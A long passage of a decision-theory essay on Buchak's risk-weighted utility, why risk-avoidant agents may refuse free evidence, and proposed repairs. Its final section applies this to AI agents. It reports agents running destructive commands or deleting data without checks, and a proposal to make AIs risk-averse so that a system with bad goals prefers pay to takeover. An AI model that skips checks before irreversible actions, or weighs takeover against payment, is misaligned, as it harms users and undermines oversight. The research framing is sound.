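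They also assume that an act of inquiry is epistemically rational if it promotes epistemic goods, which they measure by accuracy. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against basing what people ought to believe on the value of having certain beliefs. One reason to doubt the assumption is that someone could have weak evidence for a claim but learn the truth later only if she ignores that evidence now and adopts a credence of 0.5. Ignoring it would make her more accurate in the long run, but it doesn't seem epistemically rational.

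Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that such cases count against judging beliefs by their consequences, but not against judging acts of inquiry that way. Suppose a quick test would destroy the only sample and prevent a more conclusive test later. It seems epistemically responsible to wait, even though our beliefs will be less accurate in the meantime.

Their argument also considers accuracy about only one proposition, so it avoids having to compare accuracy about important scientific theories with accuracy about the number of blades of grass on a lawn. But someone might value things besides accuracy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* mentions wisdom, understanding and the love of truth as candidates. If one of these requires evidence, there could be a duty to look that the theorem doesn't rule out. A defender of Buchak's suggestion would then have to explain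 why this good requires looking when the agent's own assessment of accuracy favours not looking.

### Whose attitude to risk?

The most direct way to defend the epistemic duty to look at evidence is to say that Rhoda's attitude to risk has no place in epistemology. She could apply r(p) = p² when prizes are at stake but judge inquiries by their ordinary expected accuracy. The Brier score would then be a suitable measure of accuracy for her, and by Oddie's theorem she should always look at free evidence that might change her credence.

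Campbell-Moore and Salow give two reasons against this. First, the risk function describes how an agent pursues her goals, so it should still apply when her goal is accuracy. Second, they expect practical and epistemic standards to agree for someone who wants only to be accurate. If epistemic rationality ignored risk, such a person could have a practical duty to avoid evidence and an epistemic duty to gather it, even though both duties served the same goal.

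The second reason is strong but not decisive, because someone who already accepts that the two kinds of rationality can conflict might accept a conflict here too. But this defence has to remove Rhoda's risk function from both the choice of measure and the weighting of scores. If she used ordinary expectations with the adjusted Brier score, looking and not looking would both be worth exactly −0.35 in the main example, so she would still have no duty to look.

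Another possibility is to consider every reasonable attitude to risk, not just the agent's own. An inquiry would then be permissible if some reasonable risk function, together with a measure that suited it, recommended it, and required only if all of them did. Even Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is reasonable, and it always recommends looking, so looking would always be permissible, even for Rhoda. But it would not always be required, because Rhoda's own risk function would sometimes recommend against it.

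### Does the measure have to fit the agent?

No accuracy measure can be strictly proper for both an expected utility maximizer and Rhoda. Campbell-Moore and Salow take this from a result by Pettigrew, which also holds for many other pairs of risk functions. So if rational agents must think their own credences best, people with different attitudes to risk can't all be pursuing the same epistemic value.

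This is awkward for REU theory, because an agent's attitude to risk should be separate from her utilities. But when she pursues accuracy, her attitude to risk limits how she can value the outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit a referee with observing that this may be a problem for the theory in itself.

Their theorem doesn't depend on how this is resolved. There might be one correct measure for each risk function, each agent might be free to choose from several, or an act might be permissible if any suitable measure favoured it. Since a single set of credences works for all suitable measures, Rhoda should avoid the evidence in all three cases.

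A weaker requirement changes the results more. Suppose an agent only has to think that no other credence would be more accurate than her own, which allows ties. Oddie's theorem then implies only that looking at the evidence is never worse for an expected utility maximizer, so even she might have no duty to look. For risk-avoidant agents, the corresponding result is that in some cases looking is never better than not looking.

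Campbell-Moore and Salow think a connection between avoiding risk and avoiding evidence is still likely on almost every view, since it would be surprising if looking and not looking always tied exactly in those cases. Any agent whose measure is strictly r-proper should still avoid the evidence. The connection disappears only if ties are allowed, any reasonable attitude to risk may be used, and looking is required only when every suitable measure ranks it strictly higher. In that case, looking is always permitted but not always required, whether or not risk-avoidance is rational.

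### Should Rhoda conditionalize?

The theorem as stated also assumes that Rhoda will conditionalize on what she learns. One standard argument for conditionalizing is that it maximizes expected accuracy, but that isn't what she maximizes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, find that whether accuracy gives her a reason to conditionalize depends on when she chooses her new credence.

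If she has already learned that E is true, she considers only the states in which it is. By an r-proper measure, her best credence is then the one she would get by conditionalizing. But if she chooses a plan before she learns anything, she may prefer a different response. Suppose her credence in X is 0.75 and E is as likely to be true as false. Conditionalizing would change her credence in X to 0.7 if she learns E and to 0.8 if she learns that E is false. Her best plan is to keep 0.75 whatever she learns. By the adjusted Brier score, this plan is worth −0.375 and conditionalizing is worth −0.385.

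*Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020) describes a similar conflict with conditionalization for other risk-sensitive rules for choosing new credences.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that Rhoda should conditionalize anyway. She rationally drops her plan to keep L1 when she learns that her ticket is among 1–11. A plan for changing her credences is no more binding than that one, because she will prefer to conditionalize once she learns the evidence. They acknowledge that an advocate of resolute choice would reject this argument. A resolute agent could look at the evidence and keep her credence at 0.75, so looking would do no harm, but she would also learn nothing from it about X.

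In any case, the theorem doesn't require conditionalization exactly. It holds for any way of updating that meets four conditions:

- Small changes in the agent's earlier credences make only small changes in her later ones.
- Learning something she was already certain of changes nothing.
- If E is relevant to X by her earlier credences, learning whether E is true changes her credence in X.
- If X is sufficiently probable whether or not E is true, her credence in X stays above 0.5 whichever she learns.

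The plan to always keep 0.75 violates the third condition. Someone who wants to defend the duty to look by changing how Rhoda updates would probably have to reject the third or fourth condition. Rejecting the third would allow her to ignore relevant evidence, which would be a strange way to defend a duty to gather it.

### Which side should give way?

Campbell-Moore and Salow don't say whether their result counts against REU theory or against the duty to look. Someone who is sure that the pursuit of truth always requires looking at free evidence can treat the result as a new objection to the theory. If they are instead sure that Rhoda is rational, they can conclude that even a person who cares only about the truth may sometimes refuse free evidence. A third option the paper mentions is to accept that some kinds of risk-avoidance are rational but deny that Buchak's theory describes them correctly.

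The result has not yet led to much debate. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that risk-sensitive agents sometimes have an epistemic duty not to investigate, and cites no reply. The assumption most open to challenge is that a person's attitude to risk should affect how she pursues the truth. A defender of Buchak's suggestion could reject this assumption and keep the duty to look at the evidence, but would then have to explain why someone may be cautious in pursuing every goal except accuracy.

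## Can the theory be changed so that free evidence is always welcome?

Someone who likes Rhoda's caution but not her refusals might look for a version of the theory in which she welcomes the news about tickets 1–11. The problem is that a "yes" makes her switch to L2, although beforehand she prefers L1. A repair could change her attitude to risk when she learns something, or let her keep counting outcomes that can no longer occur. It could also weaken the principle she violates instead of changing her, or redescribe what she cares about.

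### A risk function that changes with the news

Briggs suggests that an agent's risk function might change when she learns something, as her credences do. In the theory as it stands, Rhoda squares probabilities both before and after the news. If she used a different function after the news, she might keep L1, and then she would have no reason to avoid listening.

The change would have to be large. After a "yes", L2 gives a 10/11 chance of 2,000, which is worth r(10/11) × 2,000 to her. She keeps L1 only if this is no more than 1,000, so the new r(10/11) must be at most 0.5, compared with 0.826 under her present function. She would then have to give a 10/11 chance of an improvement no more weight than an expected utility maximizer gives an even chance.

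This would help Rhoda in one of the Allais choices and harm her in the other. After a "yes", L3 is the same lottery as L1, and L4 is the same as L2, so a new function that makes her keep L1 will also make her switch from L4 to L3. She would then give up as much as 7.9 utils to avoid the news when choosing between L3 and L4.

A new value of exactly 0.5 would leave Rhoda indifferent after a "yes", so she could follow either plan. But if the larger prize were 2,100 instead of 2,000, she would make the same plans beforehand, and the value would have to be 1,000/2,100, or about 0.476, to leave her indifferent.

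No rule for revising r can avoid this problem if it uses only the old function, her credences and what she has learned. Under such a rule, her later preferences are the same whatever the other 89 tickets would have paid. She would welcome evidence in every decision only if her earlier preferences agreed with these later ones, so her earlier preferences could not depend on the other tickets either. They would then satisfy the Sure-Thing Principle, and she would be an expected utility maximizer.

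The rule might instead take account of what the other tickets would have paid. Suppose Rhoda compares a sure amount on tickets 1–11 with nothing on ticket 1 and a larger amount on tickets 2–11. To rank such pairs after a "yes" as she ranked them before, she needs these values:

| Prize on tickets 12–100 | New r(10/11) that she needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.826 |
| 1,000 | 0.476, 0.334 or some other value, depending on the amounts |
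| At least the larger amount | 0.904 |

The middle row rules out even this more flexible rule. Before the news, Rhoda is indifferent between L2 and a lottery that pays about 952 on tickets 1–11 and 1,000 on the rest. To remain indifferent after a "yes", she needs a new r(10/11) of 952/2,000, or 0.476. She is also indifferent beforehand between L1 and a version of L2 whose largest prize is 2,990. To remain indifferent between those two, she needs r(10/11) to be 1,000/2,990, or 0.334. No single function gives both values, so she would need a different function for each pair of options.

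A risk function that varied in this way would no longer describe an attitude to risk. In Buchak's theory, r(p) measures how much a prize matters when an agent gets it only in the best event and that event has probability p. The revised function would mostly record which lottery Rhoda had been holding. It would also affect unrelated decisions. Suppose that after a "yes" a friend offers to sell her a separate 10/11 chance of 2,000 utils. Before the news she would have paid up to 1,653 utils for it, but now she would pay no more than 1,000. She could avoid this by limiting the change to the lottery already under way, but then she would not really be changing her risk function.

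### Counting what can no longer happen

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed a change limited in this way for agents who violate the independence axiom. Lotito describes two equivalent ways to write it. In one, the agent keeps applying her original formula to the whole lottery, including prizes she now knows she will not get. In the other, she evaluates only the prizes she can still get, using a new formula derived from the old one by holding the lost prizes fixed. The new formula need not be an REU formula with a different r, so it avoids the conflict between 0.476 and 0.334.

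After a "yes", Rhoda would still compare 1,000 with 990.1 and keep L1. In the other Allais choice, she would still compare 12.1 with 20 and keep L4. So she could listen in both cases and would accept any bonus for doing so. The same is true in every decision because, like a resolute agent, she carries out the plan she liked best at the start. But a resolute agent may have to take an option she no longer prefers, whereas on Machina's proposal, Rhoda still prefers L1 when she takes it.

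The obvious objection is that outcomes which cannot occur should not matter. In Raiffa's version of the example, Rhoda has drawn a white ball and must choose between a sure 1,000 and a 10/11 chance of 2,000. Raiffa asked whether her choice should depend on what an orange ball would have paid. If she follows the proposal, it does:

| Prize for an orange ball | Value of the sure sum | Value of the gamble | Her choice after a white ball |
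|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 20 | Gamble |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990.1 | Sure sum |
| 2,000 | 1,792.1 | 1,960.2 | Gamble |

She takes the sure sum only if the orange prize was between about 444 and 1,056. If she had forgotten the amount, she would have to look it up before choosing, even though she is holding a white ball and can no longer win the orange prize.

In a passage that Lotito quotes, Machina replies that the risk is gone in the sense that the agent has "consumed" it, but that it is still relevant. Similarly, someone choosing a dessert may sensibly consider the main course she has already eaten. A defender can add that, before the draw, Rhoda's ranking of the prizes on tickets 1–11 already depended on the prizes on the other tickets. Anyone who insists that this dependence must disappear after the draw is imposing on her later choices the kind of separation between events that she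 rejects in her earlier ones.

The comparison with a meal works because the meal has left the diner full. Past risks can also affect what is fair. If two patients need the same kidney and a hospital draws lots, the loser's earlier chance helps make the result fair and gives the hospital a reason not to draw again. But the 89 missing tickets have no such effect on Rhoda. She feels no relief or disappointment about them, since, by stipulation, only the prizes matter to her.

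The proposal also fits poorly with the reasons for REU theory. Buchak describes an option's value as an assessment of how well it might realize some of the agent's aims. A prize that Rhoda can no longer win cannot help realize any of her aims, so it is unclear why it should still affect her choice.

Someone who accepts the proposal anyway needs to say how far back in time it applies. If Rhoda starts her decision tree at 8:55, before she takes a ball from the urn, she should choose the sure sum, but if she starts it at 9:05, she should choose the gamble. She has also faced many other risks in her life, and if they all count, she may need to know what she might have won years ago to decide what to do today.

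### A principle for people who keep to their plans

Ye leaves the REU formula as it is and restates the principle about evidence. The new principle, the Comparative Value of Evidence for the Resolute, applies to an agent who can perform one of two experiments before a decision, at negligible cost. If she is certain to follow whichever plan was best in advance, out of those she could carry out after the experiment she chose, she should rate the more informative experiment at least as highly as the other. Deciding straight away counts as the least informative experiment, so the principle also covers the choice between gathering evidence and not gathering it.

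The argument is that a more informative experiment makes more plans available. Ye compares two weather forecasts, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. If someone takes an umbrella exactly when the weaker forecast predicts rain, she will have it on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. She can get the same result from the better forecast by adding some randomness. She takes the umbrella with probability 7/8 when it predicts rain and 1/8 when it does not:

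Chance of having the umbrella on a wet day = 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8

Chance of having it on a dry day = 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2

The better forecast also lets her have the umbrella on 90% of wet days and only 10% of dry ones, which the weaker forecast does not. Ye uses Blackwell's definition of a more informative experiment to prove that the same connection holds in general. If an agent judges all her plans by the same standard and carries out the best one, having more plans to choose from cannot make her worse off by that standard.

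This reasoning does not depend on r, so Ye argues that people who reject expected utility theory can accept the principle. Some of their theories only specify which options are permissible, without ranking them all. For those theories, the argument also requires that a permissible option remain permissible when other options are removed. According to Ye, rank-dependent utility theory and many theories of imprecise credence meet this condition, but regret theory does not.

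Resolute Rhoda is merely indifferent to the news about tickets 1–11. The first oil example, in which she could sell her land for 0.7, shows more of what the principle adds:

| | Value to sophisticated Rhoda | Value to resolute Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| Learning for certain whether there is oil | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The unreliable survey | 0.682 | 0.70 |
| No information | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Resolute Rhoda never ranks a less informative experiment above a more informative one, but sophisticated Rhoda ranks the survey below having no information.

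The principle also covers agents who doubt their own reasoning, because it requires only that they be certain of carrying out their plans. Ann, who feared overreacting to a coin toss, refused to see the result if her credence in overreacting was above 1/7. If a machine saw the result instead and placed the bet she had chosen in advance for that result, she could expect to win a third of a dollar, however badly she might have reasoned for herself. Ye mentions such devices as one way to be certain of one's resoluteness.

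Sometimes the best plan is to act against one's later opinion. Ye gives a version of the unmarked clock with four positions, in which a glance makes the agent favour "even" when the hand is at an odd number and "odd" when it is at an even one. A winning bet gains 40 cents and a losing bet costs 60. If she identifies her evidence correctly 80% of the time, betting on her later credences has an expected loss of 40 cents. Planning to bet against them has an expected gain of 20 cents, so she can still profit from the evidence.

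This repair does not apply to sophisticated Rhoda, who refuses the evidence. She is certain that she would abandon L1 after a "yes", so she doesn't meet the principle's condition and can pay to avoid the news without violating it. Ye deliberately takes no side on whether rational agents must be resolute. A critic who thinks that no rational person would pay to avoid free evidence therefore still has the same complaint.

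Ahmed and Salow proposed a different replacement, which Ye considers too weak. Under their rule, a rational agent lets the answer to a question determine what she does, as long as doing so is free. They argue that gathering evidence does not achieve this in cases like Rhoda's, so she may refuse to listen. Ye points out that an agent who decides immediately already lets the answer to a trivial question, such as how a double-headed coin will land, determine what she does. So even an expected utility maximizer could satisfy the rule without waiting for any evidence.

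### Redescribing what Rhoda cares about

Pettigrew proposes keeping all of Rhoda's preferences but treating her as an expected utility maximizer, by multiplying each outcome's utility by the ratio of the outcome's weight to its probability. If this account is right, Good's theorem might seem to guarantee that she will welcome free evidence.

Pettigrew defends the method in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, by arguing that the true outcome of a choice includes the option that led to it. Getting £50 from a safe option is then a different outcome from getting £50 from a gamble. A cautious person may value the worst prize of a gamble more than the same prize for certain, because the gamble also gave her a chance of something better. She may value the best prize less than the same prize for certain, because she was lucky to get it. He compares this to moral cases, in which someone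 may reasonably regard a death she causes as worse than the same death caused by someone else.

Buchak tests the method on an option whose four outcomes have utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Rhoda gives the worst outcome a weight of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which is 1.7 times its probability, so its new utility is 1.7 × 3 = 5.1. The two middle outcomes together have a weight of 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33, which is 1.1 times their probability, so each has a new utility of 1.1 × 5 = 5.5. The best outcome has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, which is 0.4 times its probability, so its new utility is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The expected value of the new utilities is 4.14, which is also the option's REU.

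Pettigrew has to treat the two middle outcomes together. If he treated them separately, their new utilities would be either 6 and 4.5 or 5 and 6.5, depending on which he listed first. Buchak had thought this ambiguity would defeat any such method, but she grants that he has avoided it.

Her remaining objection is the one that the prizes of L2 illustrated earlier. The best outcome now has the lowest utility, and its position changes if the original utilities are all reduced by the same amount:

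| Original utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 5.5, 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 2.2, 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0, 0.4 |

The best outcome is last in the first row, between the worst and middle outcomes in the second, and first in the third. Buchak concludes that if there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks these outcomes, the new utilities cannot represent it. Someone who thinks utilities only summarize preferences doesn't need such a fact. But Buchak argues that the new utilities don't correspond to any recognizable feature of preferences either, because they combine how much Rhoda wants something with her attitude to risk.

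Even if Pettigrew can answer this, his method does not make Rhoda welcome the news. It preserves her preferences, including her preference for not listening, and changes only the explanation. If she takes L1 without listening, she gets 1,000 on every ticket, which has a new utility of 1,000. If she listens and switches after a "yes", she gets the prizes of L2, where 2,000 has a new utility of 200 and 1,000 has a new utility of 1,090. Listening therefore lowers her expected utility by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on ticket 1 and 0.1 × 800 = 80 on tickets 2–11, and raises it by 0.89 × 90 = 80.1 on the rest. The net loss is 9.9, as before. But in the new explanation, she loses utility on the ten tickets that would double her prize and gains utility on the 89 tickets whose prize stays the same.

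Good's theorem does not apply to Rhoda here because it assumes that looking does not change the utilities. Ye likewise counts an experiment as free only if neither performing it nor its result changes the utility of any outcome. The news is not free in this sense. It raises the utility of getting 1,000 on tickets 12–100 from 1,000 to 1,090, because that prize now comes from a plan that would have led her to gamble after a "yes". Once she hears a "yes", the utility of the 2,000 also rises, from 200 to about 1,818, and she switches to L2.

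Keeping the new utilities fixed would make matters worse. Suppose Rhoda keeps giving L2's larger prize a utility of 200 and its smaller prize 1,090, whatever she hears. After a "yes" she would keep L1, and after a "no" she would take L2. By these utilities, listening is worth 0.11 × 1,000 + 0.89 × 1,090 = 1,080.1, so she would give up 80 utils to hear the answer. Yet this plan gives her 1,000 on every ticket, just as L1 does without the news. Since the plan involves no risk, Pettigrew's method should give each of its prizes a utility of 1,000.

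The redescription could still help defend Rhoda's refusal. If the news changes her utilities, she resembles the reader who avoids learning who the villain is, and even someone who thinks rational agents never give up utility to avoid free evidence can accept her choice. But the same reasoning applies to news she wants. Hearing whether she holds ticket 1 lets her follow a plan that gives 1,000 on 90 tickets and 2,000 on the other ten, and in that plan the 1,000 has a new utility of 1,100. That news isn't free for her either, although she would give up 10 utils to hear it. On this account, Rhoda would satisfy the rule about free evidence mainly because news that could change her choice would rarely count as free.

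## Would a risk-sensitive artificial agent refuse free information?

An artificial agent's designers decide how it weighs risks and how it plans ahead. Rhoda's refusals depended on both, so an agent with her risk function may or may not refuse a free check. No published study appears to have tested this in a working system, so the answer for each design has to come from the theory.

### A check before an irreversible change

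Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's database and finds an old table. It can delete the table permanently or archive it. It earns $100 for deleting a table that nobody needs, $50 for archiving one, and nothing for deleting one that somebody needs. Its credence that nobody needs this table is 0.9. Before it acts, it can search for programs that still use the table, or ask its user, whose memory is imperfect. Either check is free and has a 0.2 chance of producing a warning, which would lower the agent's credence that nobody needs the table to 0.6. Without a warning, it would rise to 0.975.

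Suppose the agent values every dollar equally and has Rhoda's risk function, r(p) = p². Deleting the table straight away is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81 to it. After a warning, deleting would be worth only 0.6² × 100 = 36, so it would archive the table. If it runs the check and responds in this way, it has a 0.02 chance of earning nothing, a 0.2 chance of $50 and a 0.78 chance of $100:

REU(check) = 0.98² × 50 + 0.78² × 50 ≈ 78.4

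An agent that foresees this would pay up to $2.56 to avoid the check, and would delete the table without it. This is surprising in a cautious agent, because the check would have cut the chance of destroying needed records from 0.1 to 0.02. But six in ten warnings are false alarms, so acting on a warning is more likely to stop a safe deletion than a harmful one. An expected utility maximizer that valued every dollar equally would delete the table even after a warning, since 0.6 × 100 is more than 50, and so would not mind running the check.

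### Four designs with one risk function

The table shows what four agents with Rhoda's risk function would do, assuming each runs the check unless it has a reason not to.

| Design | Runs the check? | After a warning | Chance of deleting needed records | Value by the agent's assessment at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a policy once and carries it out | Yes | Deletes | 0.10 | 81 |
| Replans and predicts its replanning | No | (no check) | 0.10 | 81 |
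| Replans without predicting it | Yes | Archives | 0.02 | 78.4 |
| Applies its risk formula stage by stage | No | (no check) | 0.10 | 81 |

The first three agents correspond to resolute, sophisticated and naive Rhoda. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, have studied similar designs, often using conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level of 10%, CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. This 10% CVaR is a special case of the REU formula in which r stays at 0 up to a probability of 0.9 and then rises linearly to 1.

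#### A policy chosen in advance

An agent of the first design ranks complete policies by the results of whole runs. Like resolute Rhoda, it has no reason to refuse free information, because it can look and then ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that free information also cannot have negative value for agents with imprecise credences if they can ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it.

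In the database case, the agent runs the check and then deletes the table despite the warning. It never regrets looking when it judges by its original assessment, but if it reapplied its formula after the warning, it would prefer to archive the table. A developer who saw only that the agent always ran its checks could easily overestimate how careful it was.

#### Replanning at every step

Gagne and Dayan's *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example of an agent that replans without predicting that it will. The agent maximizes CVaR at a level of 10%. It has a 0.9 chance of getting 2, and otherwise reaches a state where it can take 0 for sure or gamble, with a 0.9 chance of 1 and a 0.1 chance of −2. At the start, planning to gamble is worth 0.7 and planning to take the 0 is worth 0. But if the agent reaches that state, the worst 10% of the gamble is the −2, so it takes the 0 instead.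 As *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains, a policy that was best at the start can stop being best "simply because a new piece of information is revealed".

This agent doesn't refuse information, but receiving it may leave the agent worse off by its original assessment. If it could predict its change of plan, it would give up as much as 0.7 to commit to a choice before learning whether it had reached the state with the gamble. Gagne and Dayan calculate that, to keep to its plan without committing early, it would have to change its risk level from 10% to 100% on reaching that state, which means judging the gamble by its plain average.

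A language model could fit either design. If developers trained it on the risk-weighted results of whole runs, it might learn something close to a fixed policy. If they described a risk attitude in its instructions and let it reason from scratch before every action, it would be closer to an agent that replans. Its behaviour would then depend on whether it considered what it would do after the check.

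#### One stage at a time

The fourth design applies its risk measure stage by stage, like the agents that Dillenberger studied. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes such "nested" measures as useful in reinforcement learning because earlier evaluations agree with later ones and the agent can work out its policy one step at a time. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) uses a nested measure to train a language model, treating each piece of text it produces as a stage.

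In the database case, the agent values the result of a warning at 50 and the result of no warning at 0.975² × 100, or about 95. The check is therefore worth 50 + 0.8² × 45, or about 79. The agent refuses it because deciding without it is worth 81.

Like Rhoda when she evaluates a gamble in stages, an agent of this kind may want to avoid news even when it has no decision to make. Pflug (2009), in *Part III*, of a lecture course on mathematical finance, gives an example with these final incomes:

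| Income | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the agent learns its income all at once, the worst 10% of outcomes average 0.9. Suppose it first learns whether its income will come from the pair 3 and 1 or the pair 2 and 0. Nested CVaR at the 10% level values the first pair at 1 and the second at 0. The second pair has a 10% chance, so the whole prospect is worth 0. The agent would give up to 0.9 to avoid an interim report that would not change its income.

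Kovacevic and Pflug (2014), in *Are Time Consistent Valuations Information Monotone?*, prove that this problem is general. Among nested measures that weight outcomes by rank, as REU and CVaR do, only stages that take the ordinary average or consider just the worst case guarantee that more information never lowers a prospect's value.

Nesting can also make an agent much more cautious than its risk level suggests. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the worst half of runs have an average loss of 3, but applying the same measure at each of the two steps gives a loss of 4, as if the bad transition were bound to happen twice. Gagne and Dayan describe an agent with nested CVaR that accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

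Developers could try to choose a nested measure that supports the policy they want. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to do this for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats. An agent with the resulting measures has no reason to abandon the policy. But the measures are made to fit one policy, so they describe a plan more than a general attitude to risk. A similar objection applies to a risk function that changes with the news.

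### Caution without refusal

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) examines which attitudes to risk AI agents should have. An agent that represents its user, for example by arranging meetings in the user's name, should probably share the user's attitude. For an agent that serves as a tool, developers may set or restrict the attitude to get good results. Clatterbuck and colleagues include REU among the models they describe, but they advise against treating any formal theory as the truth about users.

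Many users have the Allais preferences. By Wakker's argument, an agent that copied those preferences, replanned and predicted its own replanning would refuse free information in some cases. But a developer doesn't need a risk function just because a user is cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that in one series of experiments, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse when choosing between pairs of gambles. A developer could model such caution with a convex r or with diminishing utility for money, and only the convex r can lead the agent to refuse free information.

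Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends using a utility function. It proposes training AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over their own resources, with a utility for wealth w, in dollars, such as:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

An agent with this function prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. The purpose is to make a system with bad goals willing to cooperate for pay, since it would prefer a likely, modest payment to a less likely takeover. Forethought prefers CARA to theories like Buchak's partly because a CARA agent maximizes expected utility. Good's theorem therefore applies to such an agent.

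In the database case, $50 has about 62% of the utility of $100 for this agent, so after a warning it would archive the table, because deleting would have only a 60% chance of success. If correct deletion has a utility of 1, running the check has an expected utility of 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.62, or about 0.904, compared with 0.9 for deleting straight away. The agent would pay about 66 cents for the check, while the agent with Rhoda's risk function would pay $2.56 to avoid it. It would also make the same choice under all four designs. Pflug notes that the risk measure based on this utility function gives the same value whether it is applied stage by stage or to the whole prospect.

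Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give this attitude to four open language models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to respond as it would if given the description. They then varied the tests, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or requiring the model to act through a tool. On four such families of tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose as a CARA agent would in 90% and 95% of cases. Models trained directly on questions about gambles did so in 46% to 57%. On the two Gemma models, the direct methods did at least as well as character training.

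The match to CARA was imperfect. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question where a CARA agent would be nearly indifferent, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues tested choices between gambles, attitudes to power and survival, and general ability, among other things, but not whether the models gathered information before choosing. Good's theorem covers an exact CARA agent, and these models only approximate one, so it doesn't guarantee that they would accept a free check.

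### Why today's agents skip checks

Language-model agents, which use tools such as databases and email on a user's behalf, often act without asking or looking. None of the known causes involves a risk function. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews a test in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. In another test it reviews, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. *AgentAbstain* itself measures whether agents ask when it matters, by pairing tasks in which an agent should ask with versions in which it should act.

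Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting models to ask questions was not enough, because they either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a reference model gives to the correct answer, and the other depends on whether the query was ambiguous. Training that penalized every question could teach even an expected utility maximizer to stop asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort, so an agent that avoids them for this reason isn't refusing free evidence.

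Benchmarks may also do little to encourage checking. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), they count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if it relied on information that later proves out of date.

Other agents fail to use what they know. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) found that models often recognize a destructive command as dangerous when asked about it, but run it when acting as agents. Adding one program to review proposed actions and another to describe them more abstractly reduced risky actions by 55.3%.

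The experiment closest to the database case is in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026). Before each action that would change something, the agent predicts the intended effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests them against what it has already seen or by taking further actions that change nothing. It acts only if it has ruled out every error on the list. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the underlying model used its thinking mode, and by 25.2 points when it did not. These checks were evidently useful and underused, but nothing in the result suggests that the agents had been avoiding them because of their attitude to risk.

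An agent may forgo free information for two further reasons that could be mistaken for risk-weighting. It may not notice that anything is missing, so *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes research agents that ask about a vague query from those that state an assumption and proceed, and from those that answer as if the query were complete. It may also be too optimistic. *Subjective functions* (2025) predicts that agents that overestimate the value of their situation will avoid information because it is likely to lower their estimates.

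The theory suggests how to tell these causes apart. If a convex risk function explains the refusal, an agent that predicts how it will replan should refuse a free check with unreliable warnings but accept one that reveals the whole truth. It should also stop refusing if it can commit in advance to ignoring the result. An agent that avoids questions because they aren't free should start asking once they are, whether or not it can commit in advance.

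### Does refusing make a cautious agent less safe?

Whether the database agent refuses the check depends on how bad a mistake is compared with archiving. If everything else stays the same, the agent that replans and predicts its replanning behaves as follows:

| Payment for archiving | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below $36 | Deletes, whatever the check shows |
| $36 to $57 | Refuses the check and deletes |
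| $57 to $94 | Runs the check and acts on the result |
| $94 to $95 | Refuses the check and archives |
| Above $95 | Archives, whatever the check shows |

Refusal is dangerous only in the second row. In the fourth, the agent misses a chance to earn more but destroys nothing. A higher payment for archiving gives the agent more to lose from a mistaken deletion and less to gain from a correct one. If developers make that loss large enough compared with the gain, the agent will not delete after refusing this check.

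Even in the second row, the agent is no more likely to destroy needed records than an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities. The same holds for every convex r in a choice between a safe option and a gamble that either succeeds or fails, if the check has two possible results and only a warning would make the agent choose the safe option:

1. Let correct deletion be worth 1, mistaken deletion 0 and archiving s. Let d be the agent's credence after a warning that nobody needs the table.

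2. For every unit of probability that there is a warning, acting on it turns d units of successful deletion into archiving, each losing 1 − s. It also turns 1 − d units of mistaken deletion into archiving, each gaining s.

3. A convex r gives a unit of prevented mistakes at least as much weight as a unit of lost successes. If the agent still refuses the check, d(1 − s) must therefore be greater than (1 − d)s, which means that d is greater than s.

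4. An expected utility maximizer would then delete the table even after a warning, because deleting would have an expected utility of d and archiving only s.

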